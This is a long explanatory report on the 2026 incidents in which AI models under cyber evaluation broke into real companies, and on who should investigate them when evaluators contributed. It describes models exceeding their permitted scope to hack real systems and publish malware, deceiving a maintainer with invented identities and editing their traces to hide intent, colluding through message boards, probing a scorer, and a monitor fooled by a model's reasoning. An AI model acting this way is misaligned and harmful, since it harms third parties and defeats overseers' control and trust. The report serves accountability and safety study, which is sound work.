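# Who should investigate AI safety incidents when the evaluator contributed to them

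## What went wrong when outside evaluators tested AI models in 2026?

The companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities before release, such as breaking into computer networks. Measuring how well a model can do this requires letting it try. Developers leave some of the testing to outside evaluators, which may be private firms, non-profit groups or government institutes. In 2026, several models broke into the systems of real companies during such tests. One of them published malicious software that strangers' computers downloaded and ran, and in a separate test the same model tried to deceive volunteer programmers. The evaluators and developers did not intend any of this, but their mistakes and decisions contributed to it.

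That makes it hard to say who should investigate. The people who best understand how to test AI models work for evaluators and developers, which are often contributors to the incident, meaning that their acts or omissions helped cause it. One of the evaluators in 2026 was a government body, so the state was a contributor too.

### How the tests work

In *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, says it uses outside partners because they supply a wider range of test scenarios than it could build alone and provide an assessment from outside the company.

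Most of the tests that went wrong were capture-the-flag exercises, a format that human security specialists also train on. The evaluator invents a scenario, hides secret information (the flag) on another machine in the network, and asks the model to break in and fetch it. The model chooses its own method and should look for another if it gets stuck, so the exercise rewards persistence. Some evaluators build a larger version, called a cyber range, which simulates a whole network.

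These exercises normally run in a sandbox, an environment that engineers isolate from the developer's own infrastructure and from the public internet. OpenAI, the developer of the GPT models, gives this description of the sandbox that its own models escaped in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The escape prompted the review that uncovered many of the other incidents. An evaluator can also isolate a test only partly, sealing it off from the evaluator's internal systems but leaving it open to the internet.

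Evaluators also run these tests with some protections off. Developers usually protect public models with classifiers, which are filters that detect and block misuse. With classifiers on, a hacking test would measure the filters as much as the model, and the developer would learn little about what an attacker could do after bypassing them. Anthropic therefore ran its models without classifiers or its usual misuse monitoring, though the models kept the safety training that shapes their own behavior. Anthropic acknowledges that this is safe only if the test environment is properly contained, and says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked what its models went on to do.

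### Irregular's open connection, April to July

Irregular is a private security firm that tests models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, a pre-release evaluation involves thousands of simulations across several models, typically within 48 to 72 hours.

In one scenario, Irregular tested whether a model could help a malicious employee of a medium-sized company get into the company's live database. Irregular's engineers invented the company's name. They usually check that an invented name does not belong to a real business or website, but they missed that this one matched the domain of a real, little-known site. The instructions gave the model the name and the simulated target's internal addresses, and in the vast majority of runs the models stayed inside the simulation.

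The coincidence became dangerous because the test machines had live internet access, which neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew. Anthropic had written in its prompt that the environment was a simulation with no internet access, and had set no limits on where the model could look for the flag. Anthropic had therefore in effect told any model that came across the real company's website that the site could not be real.

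In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 failed to reach the simulated company, found the real one and broke in. It extracted credentials and accessed a database containing several hundred rows of real data. At some point in each run, the model wrote in its reasoning that the system was real. It continued anyway, and in two runs it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

Anthropic found two more incidents, each in a single run with a different fictional scenario. Irregular traces the whole issue to one scenario, which seems inconsistent with Anthropic's description. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on a public registry from which programmers install software. The package stayed up for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure.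 Early in the run, Mythos 5 had written that publishing the package would be a real attack if this were the real internet, but it then convinced itself that it wasn't. In the other incident, an unreleased research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and compromised one company's application, stopping when it concluded that the target was real.

Six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500, account for all three incidents. Irregular puts its own rate at fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. Nobody noticed the incidents because they were so rare. But low rates are a poor guide to the harm, since a single run put malicious code on 15 machines.

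In May, Google's Gemini broke into three companies during an Irregular exercise in which the fictional company again shared its name with a real one, Sabin (2026) reported in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*. Gemini used basic methods. It ended each intrusion once it determined that the company was real, according to Google, and it reportedly took no information, as Kerns (2026) noted in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*.

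Anthropic began going through its old transcripts on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It found suspicious runs the same day, stopped all its cyber evaluations, and had identified the three incidents by the next day. The earliest had happened about three months before, in April. On 27 July Anthropic notified Irregular and began contacting the three organisations. The two it reached had not noticed anything. The registry's automatic security systems had removed the malicious package at the time, but the removal did not alert Anthropic or Irregular to the test that had produced it.

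Irregular has a reasonable explanation for missing the activity. Monitoring software looks for behaviour that resembles an attack, and nearly all behaviour in a hacking test does. The runs that strayed usually did so late, often after hundreds of steps. Still, Anthropic's later review took only two days, and Anthropic concedes that both companies could have checked the internet connections before the tests and watched the logs during them.

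The other developers' disclosures followed over seven weeks. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI models had also reached the internet. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that a model had exploited a real website whose domain matched the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Meta confirmed its own incident a day later, after Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had breached a company and changed that company's internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, and Irregular replied that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, The Star, 2026).

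US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) was not convinced that only the contractor was at fault. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, she questioned the company's own containment, its ability to spot abnormal activity in real time, and its rules for authorising weaker safeguards during tests. She was asking questions, not reporting findings, but her questions concern decisions that a developer makes whichever evaluator it hires.

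Google was the last to disclose, on 18 September, after the Wall Street Journal had approached it. It had known about the hacks since the end of July and had felt that they did not require public disclosure, according to The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026).

### The AI Security Institute's test, 25 to 28 July

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is the British government's body for testing advanced AI models. On 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, AISI began a test that compared two cyber ranges, one established and one new. It ran seven models on them, for 122 runs in all. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) records that in 10 of those runs an agent (a model working by itself over many steps) took unsanctioned action on the live internet, with 19 such actions in total. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and OpenAI's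 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The Mythos 5 actions occurred in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, a very different rate from Irregular's.

Most of the 19 actions were part of one agent's sustained effort to get malicious code into a public open-source project. The agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. When somebody publicly questioned the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. It also left messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. According to OpenAI, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions relied on an access token that another developer's agent had left in public view.

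AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A diagram from its technical report, included in Willison (2026), *20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, shows that the maintainer refused the code and that a suspicious member of the public opened it only inside an isolated environment, which the agent could briefly access. AISI says that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

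AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, so this was not an escape. It wanted them to be able to download tools and work under conditions close to those of a real attacker, and it had also switched off the developers' classifiers. It had named the networks the agents could attack and several systems that were off limits, but it had not told them what they were allowed to do on the open internet.

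AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt in a number of runs, so the agent wrongly concluded that no solution existed within the permitted scope. This probably made matters worse, because an agent that thinks its task is impossible has more reason to look outside that scope. The misconfiguration cannot be the whole explanation, because in some runs agents strayed even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. The law firm Pinsent Masons counts five possible contributing factors in AISI's technical report.

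The unsanctioned behaviour began on 25 July. AISI's security team caught it on the morning of 28 July, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. AISI had nothing in place to monitor the evaluation itself. Staff ended every run and isolated the machines within about an hour of the alert, far quicker than anyone managed with Irregular's tests. OpenAI learned of its model's part on 3 August.

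### Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI, October

By the autumn, Anthropic, AISI and Irregular had all announced tighter controls. In October, agents in an evaluation involving another company, Trajectory Labs, targeted the website of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* (2026) describes three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated staff. The agents accessed no private data.

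The harm was slight, but the case shows that the problem extends beyond tests of hacking skill. It happened during an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developer intends, so precautions that apply only to cyber tests would not necessarily have covered it. The account comes from the target, whereas the public knows about the Irregular and AISI incidents mainly through companies and agencies that contributed to them.

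### Who contributed what

The table compares the parties' contributions. An entry under "developer" or "evaluator" means that party's act or omission helped cause the incident, not that the party was legally at fault.

| Incident | Evaluator | Developer | Model | Detection and delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular and Anthropic, from April | Left internet access on; chose a name that matched a real domain; missed the activity in its logs | Told the model it had no internet access; set no limits on the search; did not watch runs live | Broke into three organisations; carried on in four runs after identifying the target as real | Anthropic, from old transcripts; up to about three months |
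| Irregular and Google, May | Left internet access on; chose a name that matched a real company | Supplied the model for testing | Broke into three companies; stopped on finding they were real | Irregular told Google in late July; two to three months |
| Irregular and OpenAI, disclosed 4 August | Left internet access on; chose a name that matched a real domain | Supplied the model with reduced safeguards | Broke into a website and used credentials to operate it | Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July; OpenAI gave no date for the break-in |
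| Irregular and Meta, disclosed 5 August | Left internet access on | Supplied the model for testing | Breached a company and changed its internal systems | Irregular says it told all affected developers in late July |
| AISI, 25 to 28 July | Allowed internet access; set no rules for its use; misconfigured some prompts; had no live monitoring of the test | Anthropic and OpenAI let AISI switch off their classifiers | Took 19 unsanctioned actions, including deception of real people | AISI's security team; about three days, then one hour to contain |
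| Trajectory Labs, October | Took part in the evaluation from which the agents acted | Built the model | Probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated staff | Epoch AI, the target, published the account |

The "model" column needs care because a model's conduct can be part of the cause, but the model can't be held accountable for it. Questions about that conduct lead back to the developer that trained the model and to whoever set the task. Conduct also varied between models. Opus 4.7 kept going where a newer Anthropic model stopped, though Anthropic warns against reading much into this because these were isolated events and not a controlled comparison.

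### Accident and choice

Irregular left a connection open by accident. AISI opened one deliberately because it judged that realism was worth the risk, and says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models became more capable. Irregular needed someone to check that the environment matched its description, but such a check would not have helped AISI, whose connection was working as its staff intended.

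Both accidents and choices contributed to each incident. AISI's faulty prompts were accidents. Running Claude without classifiers in Irregular's environments was a choice, and so was reading transcripts afterward instead of monitoring the runs. The cause of the open internet connection is also less clear than the word "misconfiguration" suggests. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards, which left it unclear how tests that typically had internet access should run. Irregular argues that controlled internet access is sometimes critical to a realistic test. If the two sides had never settled which tests should be online, part of the fault lay in their agreement, and an engineer who looked only for a wrong setting would miss it.

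An investigator can learn how an accident happened from configuration files and network logs, but understanding a bad decision requires the emails and approvals that record who asked for internet access, who agreed to lower the safeguards, and whether anyone objected. AISI points out that its settings had been common practice in the field. That is a fair defence of the staff who ran the test, but it also adds developers to the list of contributors, because evaluators can switch off a developer's classifiers only with the developer's consent. OpenAI has promised to review how it assesses requests for internet access or lowered safeguards, which implies that it decides on such requests.

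### Six tests of a credible investigator

An investigation here means an inquiry after an incident into what happened and why, as distinct from testing a model or auditing a company's routine practice. The events of 2026 suggest six criteria for judging a proposed investigator. An investigator may meet some and fail others, and meeting one can sometimes make another harder to meet.

*Independence from every contributor* means that the investigator had no part in causing the incident and would not gain or lose from the inquiry's findings about anyone who did. In the AISI case, an investigator with no ties to AISI would still fail this test if it had a commercial relationship with Anthropic or OpenAI, because both companies' models acted and both companies had allowed their classifiers to be off. Another arm of the British government would also have difficulty meeting it, because AISI is part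 of that government.

*Expertise* is the ability to read long agent transcripts alongside network logs and to tell a legitimate move in a hacking exercise from one that goes outside the exercise. Irregular's trouble with its own logs shows how specialised this skill is. Few people have it, and many of them work for developers or evaluators, so a strict rule on independence reduces the number of experts available.

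*Access* means seeing the evidence: prompts, transcripts, logs, configuration records, and the models if the investigator wants to rerun a test. It depends heavily on scope, meaning the dates, systems, people and questions an investigator may examine. When METR (2026), a non-profit evaluator, investigated the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI defined the dates in scope. Anthropic planned to give METR all the transcripts from its own three incidents. Transcripts record what the model did, but evidence of the "misunderstanding" that Anthropic describes between itself and Irregular would be in contracts and correspondence.

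*Power to compel evidence* is a legal right to demand documents and testimony, with a penalty for refusal. A company that grants access voluntarily can withdraw it as soon as a question is awkward. The Record's *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* reports that a reporter asked Irregular, in the week of Meta's disclosure, whether any other clients had suffered the same problem, and the firm would not go into further details. Irregular later said that by then it had already notified every developer concerned, including Google. The reporter could not compel an answer, and a senator's letter does not by itself oblige anyone to give one.

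*Freedom to publish* means that the investigator decides what the public report includes, and that no contributor has a redaction right, the power to remove information before publication. Some secrecy is legitimate. Anthropic held back most of its transcripts to protect the organisations its models had broken into, and a fully independent investigator might well have done the same. It becomes a problem when a contributor makes that decision alone, as Google did when it judged that three break-ins did not warrant an announcement.

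*Speed* covers both how soon an investigator can start and how soon the findings reach people who could act on them. The same fault in Irregular's environments affected four developers' models before anyone understood it, so a prompt inquiry into the first break-in might have prevented the later ones. Irregular had repaired the fault before Anthropic's announcement on 30 July, and any outsider who arrived after the repair would have had to reconstruct the original environment from records. The evaluator's own staff are likely to contain an incident faster than any outside body could. AISI shut its test down within an hour, before most outsiders could have found out whom to contact.

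## Can the evaluator or the developer investigate its own incident?

Insiders can still investigate faster than outsiders after they have shut a test down. When the alert reached AISI on 28 July, the team running the evaluation began reading the agent's activity within minutes, since it had the logs and knew what the agent should have been doing. Over the following days, staff reviewed all 122 runs using automated scans and expert reading. AISI published its findings a week after the alert, when an outside body might still have been negotiating for access.

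Quick work by one contributor can also protect others: Irregular alerted OpenAI only two days after hearing from Anthropic.

A developer can also run experiments that most outsiders can't. It can restart its model from any point in an incident, change what the model sees, and inspect the model's internal activity. Its staff may talk more openly to colleagues than to a stranger who might publish what they say. Anthropic says its July response followed the culture of the "blameless postmortem", a software engineering practice of looking for faults in the system rather than a culprit. Whoever has to repair the system also needs to understand the failure.

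Contributors should therefore investigate their own incidents, but that doesn't mean others can rely on their findings. Irregular, AISI and Anthropic have each published an account, and the accounts differ widely in how much a reader can verify.

### How many incidents were there?

Irregular's August post gives no total. The company wrote of "a handful" of cases, and said its clients' disclosures all concerned the "same underlying issue" and were not materially separate incidents. Alan Woodward, a computer science professor at the University of Surrey, disagreed in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, arguing that several incidents with a shared root cause are still several incidents. He is right on the point that matters most to the victims, because a company whose database a model broke into suffered its own break-in, whatever else happened through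 the same open connection.

Woodward also saw a contradiction, because Irregular went on to describe internet access as a problem behind many incidents at multiple organisations. That criticism seems too strong, since Irregular may have been thinking of AISI's incident and the Hugging Face break-in, neither of which involved its own environments. But readers shouldn't have to guess which incidents Irregular meant, and a short list of dates, clients and targets would have made this clear.

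The timing of the post raises a further doubt. Irregular wrote at the top that it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but further down it mentioned only "some of the relevant parties". Google already knew of its own case and did not disclose it until September. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, which would be a reasonable explanation, but it would also mean that a contractor cannot fully account for its own error until every client agrees.

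One of The Record's complaints is that Irregular did not state whether anyone had notified the affected third parties, but the post says they were told.

AISI reported its counts much better than Irregular did. It named the models and gave the number of runs for the two that strayed, so a reader can calculate how often each did so. Irregular published a rate without either of the two numbers used to calculate it, so nobody outside Irregular can check it.

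Anthropic also gave exact numbers, but they were incomplete. In a September alignment assessment (a study of whether its models had behaved as intended), it disclosed a fourth incident, from January, which moves the earliest known break-in back by three months. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally cut off its own target by giving it another machine's network address. The model tried to abort because it could no longer solve the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's own testing software prevented this. It tried to give up seven more times. Eventually it found a way onto the internet, took administrator control of a third party's machine, collected more credentials and read one person's private information. It stopped only when it reached its limit on text.

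The July review missed this because Anthropic read only the 141,006 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It had relied on an AI agent's search to find them, and the search overlooked a set of transcripts from machines that were also online. Anthropic noticed the mistake itself in August, while assembling a complete set for METR's planned review.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan selected. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else of similar severity.

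That is far more reassuring than the July result, though it still depends on Claude's judgement of Claude. Anthropic found that one of its existing monitors, built on Claude Opus 4.8, would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the malicious package incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to classify everything as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The wider search did find that incident again, so it evidently did not make the same error, but an outsider cannot tell how well it would detect an incident that nobody already knew about.

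### What caused them?

Irregular explained the clash between its fictional company and a real one by saying that its staff made an oversight, that the real site was obscure, and that new sites can appear after a test has been designed. Woodward read these as a process failure, an unavoidable limitation and an accident of timing, and said only one could be the actual cause. The first two seem compatible, since a careless check is more likely to miss an obscure site. The third does not fit, because Irregular's account implies that the site already existed when staff first checked the name. One remedy Irregular proposed, rechecking names before each run, would have helped here only by giving staff another chance to notice the real site.

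Irregular says much less about the open internet connection, which it calls unintentional without explaining who had enabled it or how.

Anthropic's explanation changed considerably between July and September. In July it judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which the fault lies in the model's own behaviour. It said the prompt had misled Claude, which had "arguably reasonably" taken real systems for simulated ones. Anthropic still criticised how far Mythos 5 had gone to publish its package, but was somewhat encouraged that the research model had stopped when it recognised a real target.

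By 31 August, Anthropic was describing an operational failure and two alignment problems in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). One was "motivated reasoning", meaning that the models may have interpreted evidence in ways that let them keep believing in the simulation. The other was a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

In its September assessment, Anthropic went further and withdrew part of its July interpretation. It conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs when its only evidence was what Claude had said about them. Three sets of experiments led to the change.

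The first concerned Mythos 5 and the malicious package. Anthropic took the evidence the model had received during the run and showed it, one item at a time, to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79% of the items probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise a real system but mostly failed to do so once committed to a plan.

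Anthropic also resampled the run, restarting the model from a chosen point after editing what it had just seen. In replays starting just before the model committed to publishing the package, Anthropic added stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the sandbox stayed at about 45%. If an honest mistake had caused the behaviour, correcting the mistake should have changed it.

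However, when Anthropic added a line explicitly stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never published the package by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The second set of experiments undercut the optimism expressed in July about the research model. Anthropic replayed the model's run from the point where the model had recognised a real company. It backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of replays, so its restraint in the original run may have been luck. Anthropic points out that the model might still have stopped later, since even a small chance of stopping at each step adds up over a long run.

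Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly identified its target as a real company but treated access as permitted. In Anthropic's replays, adding a registration record for the company's website barely changed how often the model engaged with the site. A notice on the site that access was not permitted cut the rate from about 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining engagement was read-only.

The September account also revised the description of the damage. Opus 4.7 had deleted a user account and downloaded email addresses and chat histories, which is worse than the extracted credentials and database access described in July. But Anthropic now believes that all 15 systems that ran the malicious package belonged to security vendors, which had deliberately installed it in isolated environments to inspect it. Even so, one vendor leaked the credentials that Mythos 5 used to get into its database.

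These experiments also have weaknesses. Anthropic relied heavily on language models to classify the results and could not check every classification by hand. It had not yet studied the January incident as deeply, and it found no single root cause in the models' training. Its attempts to read the models' internal states gave only weak evidence that Mythos 5 privately doubted the simulation.

The new diagnosis also did not replace the old one, since Anthropic still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment. An open connection and a reckless model can both be necessary causes of the same break-in, and the dispute is about which one deserves more attention.

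AISI's explanation developed similarly. Its August report listed both its own errors and the agent's persistence. In October, AISI (2026) published an investigation of how alignment failures had contributed, while maintaining that a test environment must prevent harm however the model behaves. The accompanying technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), describes simulated replications of the original test. Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other developers' models gave similar but less marked results.

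AISI has been less forthcoming about the decision to leave internet access open. Some observers thought the models obviously should not have had this access, particularly after the Hugging Face break-in, according to Schneier on Security's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026). AISI's agents began straying four days after OpenAI disclosed that break-in. AISI did not say in its August summary whether anyone reconsidered the test during those four days, which an outside investigator would surely have asked.

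### Did they fix the problem?

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and promised that before resuming them it would tighten controls on internet access, monitor tests as they run, and reassess how it designs evaluations. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had made all three changes and could resume most of its testing, though more work remained.

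The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security, supported the work. Its expertise makes the repairs more likely to be sound, but its involvement does not make the exercise independent, because the NCSC belongs to the same government as AISI. Its support was also for strengthening security and improving decisions about risk, not for finding out who had approved the July test and why.

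Anthropic's August rules for outside evaluators address the known faults. Tests should run without internet access by default, and evaluators should verify this before each test. They should also confirm that the challenge can be solved, state what is in scope, and run a monitor that can end the exercise. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet instead of saying that there is none. That last rule corrects wording Anthropic itself had used, and the company says it follows the same practices internally. It also admitted that its security drive in the spring had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

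Irregular promised more manual review, better monitoring and an internal team to challenge its assumptions. It said its audit was continuing and that it would publish a white paper on best practice, but gave no date. Woodward complained that the post named nobody responsible for the corrections and gave outsiders no criteria for verifying them. Irregular also said its logs are hard to monitor. Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, thought a firm should have solved that problem before selling the service.

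AISI's approach is better because AISI made specific commitments in August and reported on them in October, but it decided for itself that it had met them.

### What does each party gain from its diagnosis?

A developer has a reason to blame the test environment, because it can replace the contractor responsible for a faulty environment, while a misaligned model is its own product and may need retraining. OpenAI attributed its Irregular incident to "a testing-environment misconfiguration". The Record reported that Meta and Anthropic also pointed to Irregular's environment. Anthropic's first diagnosis fits this incentive, and it proved too favorable to the model.

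The second diagnosis went against that interest, which counts in its favour, but Anthropic also stood to gain from it. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, so readers learn that the model that did worst is an older one and that its successors do better. Anthropic also cites the findings to support a policy it favours, a coordinated slowing of AI development. Pinsent Masons noted that some commentators wondered whether the incidents were a stunt to show off how powerful the models are.

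Woodward and Rogoyski, in *Anthropic's AI cyber incidents raise questions*, called the August statement more candid than most but objected that phrases such as "motivated reasoning" attribute intentions to software. Such language could also shift attention from the people who wrote the prompt to the model that followed it. Anthropic's September assessment uses "biased reasoning" instead, although it still describes the models as reckless.

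A vendor benefits from describing an error as shared. If the whole industry lacks standards for internet access, Irregular looks less careless, and its white paper would make it part of the solution. Treating all the break-ins as one issue also makes them look like a single lapse. Irregular also has to please the developers who pay it, and it suits them that Irregular wrote that the incident revealed nothing particularly notable about any specific model's behaviour. Anthropic's later experiments contradict that conclusion.

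A public evaluator benefits from emphasising the model's behaviour, because it can then present a failed test as a discovery. AISI wrote that it exists to uncover exactly this kind of behaviour, and that it had done so in a "controlled evaluation". "Controlled" is too favourable a description, because agents had been acting against real people for about three days before anyone noticed.

But AISI also has a reason to be gentle with developers, since it depends on them for access. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released the model in September without submitting it to AISI, the first time the company had bypassed the institute. This may have had nothing to do with the incident, and AISI's own pause in testing may partly explain it. Still, a public evaluator that criticises a developer has to consider whether it will get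 access to the developer's next model.

An account can be true even if it benefits the party giving it. Irregular benefits from saying that others shared the error, but Anthropic, which would benefit from denying it, agreed that both companies could have checked the connections. AISI benefits from stressing how badly Mythos 5 behaved, but Anthropic's experiments on its own model support AISI's account. Admissions against a party's own interest, and findings that parties with opposed interests agree on, deserve more weight than claims that serve the party making them.

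When the evaluator and the developer disagree, their motives are a reason to look for other evidence. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI differ on whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they realise they are being tested. The first explanation is better news for a developer. Anthropic acknowledges that the two are hard to tell apart, since its newer models did harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in those tests.

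### Which claims could an outsider check?

Woodward's most serious charge against Irregular was that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". It is also useful to ask whether an outside reader could falsify the other accounts. The table lists some of the main claims and what it would take to test each one.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Who could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Irregular: the issue came from a single scenario | Configuration records and a list of affected runs | Irregular; each client for its own runs. Anthropic's account already conflicts with the claim |
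| Irregular: fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations strayed | The number of simulations and the number that strayed | Irregular |
| AISI: a maintainer refused the malicious code | The maintainer's testimony and the records of GitHub, the platform that hosts the project | Anyone they will talk to, though AISI and GitHub have removed material that the agent left there |
| AISI: staff contained the incident within about an hour | Alert and shutdown logs | Anyone to whom AISI gives access |
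| Anthropic: Mythos 5 explained away signs of a real internet | The transcript of the run | Anyone, because Anthropic has published it |
| Anthropic: stronger signs of a real internet did not change what Mythos 5 did | New replays of the edited transcript | Researchers with access to Mythos 5 |
| Anthropic: the wider search found no other incident of similar severity | The transcripts, or a sample that Anthropic did not choose | A reviewer whom Anthropic admits |

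Anthropic's account is strongest on the model's behaviour, because a sceptic can read the whole malicious package run and dispute Anthropic's interpretation. There is much less public evidence about the human decisions. Neither Anthropic's account nor Irregular's includes the messages in which the two companies discussed internet access, so an outsider cannot tell which of them misunderstood the other.

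## How independent were METR's investigations?

An outsider who could read both companies' records might settle who misunderstood whom. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each turned to METR, a non-profit that tests how much AI models can do on their own and whether they could cause a catastrophe. METR is itself an evaluator and already worked with both companies.

Besides investigating incidents, METR carries out risk reviews, which assess how dangerous a company's models are in general, whether or not anything has gone wrong. By early November, METR had published several risk reviews but apparently only one investigation of a break-in, the attack by OpenAI's models on Hugging Face.

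### What METR asked for

METR published a proposal for such investigations on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log every serious case of an agent acting against its users' or developer's intentions, and to investigate the worst cases in depth. It wants independent researchers to lead those investigations or at least review them closely. METR had already documented 44 cases in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a review in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part.

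Some of METR's questions for investigators are about the behaviour itself: which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. Others are about causes and remedies: whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's planned remedies would work.

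METR says that to answer these questions, investigators need to run all the models involved and try to reproduce what they did. They also need complete transcripts or test environments, interviews with staff, and a way to search the training data for similar conduct. For a more thorough inquiry, METR suggests ablations, which remove part of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changes. A full investigation could take weeks or months, though METR accepts that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

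None of the questions The Decoder lists covers who approved a test or who checked its environment. That is understandable for an organisation that studies models, but it leaves part of the incident unexamined when an evaluator's decisions contributed to it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running the test itself when its models attacked Hugging Face, so it was both the developer and the evaluator. The test's tasks came from ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises that other researchers had built. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, starting on 7 July.

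The main outside account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but METR found that about 1,200 of them were exchanging messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. The Decoder reported that Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI later said that the agents had also compromised credentials on four other platforms. OpenAI took at least a week to realise that its own models were responsible, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

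METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, whereas early reports said they wanted to steal the answers to their exercises. A developer that believed the early reports might try to prevent another attack by locking away the answers, which would leave the agents with the same reason to attack.

### Six days at OpenAI

METR and OpenAI agreed terms on 29 July, and the investigators arrived the same evening. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra from METR, and Ryan Greenblatt from the AI safety group Redwood Research, who was under contract to METR. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited them back twice in August, which made six days in all. METR published its report on 26 August. It took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

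OpenAI set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to an internal software store that day, and 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The transcripts supported the end date, which was reasonable for an inquiry into Hugging Face alone.

But the dates prevented METR from investigating two things OpenAI had described in a conference talk: agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and they kept compromising OpenAI's own infrastructure after 13 July. METR also could not check whether 26 June was really the first such access, or whether the agents had used the same message board to attack anyone else.

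Within those dates, METR had seven questions to answer. Six were close to questions in its own proposal: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked METR to add the seventh, whether the nature of the ExploitGym exercises had contributed.

METR's only question about human contributors was whether the exercises in ExploitGym, which outsiders built, had contributed to the agents' cheating. METR found that they had. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into in the intended way, which gave many agents a reason to cheat. METR did not ask the same question about OpenAI, which chose the exercises and ran them in its own sandbox. The agreement excluded OpenAI's internal investigation, its planned remedies and the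 effectiveness of its safeguards.

METR also had to leave out three topics from its own proposal: whether the attack was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done more serious harm in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

OpenAI agreed from the start that METR could outline the scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted the agents' reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 direct quotations, so METR paraphrased some of the rest. OpenAI also removed some figures and some background on how the main model had been trained and used. METR states that, apart from the places METR marked, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions.

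OpenAI also commented on the draft, and METR changed the draft's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response. These changes are harder to assess than the redactions, which are marked, because readers can't tell whether a sentence was softened.

### How much could METR check for itself?

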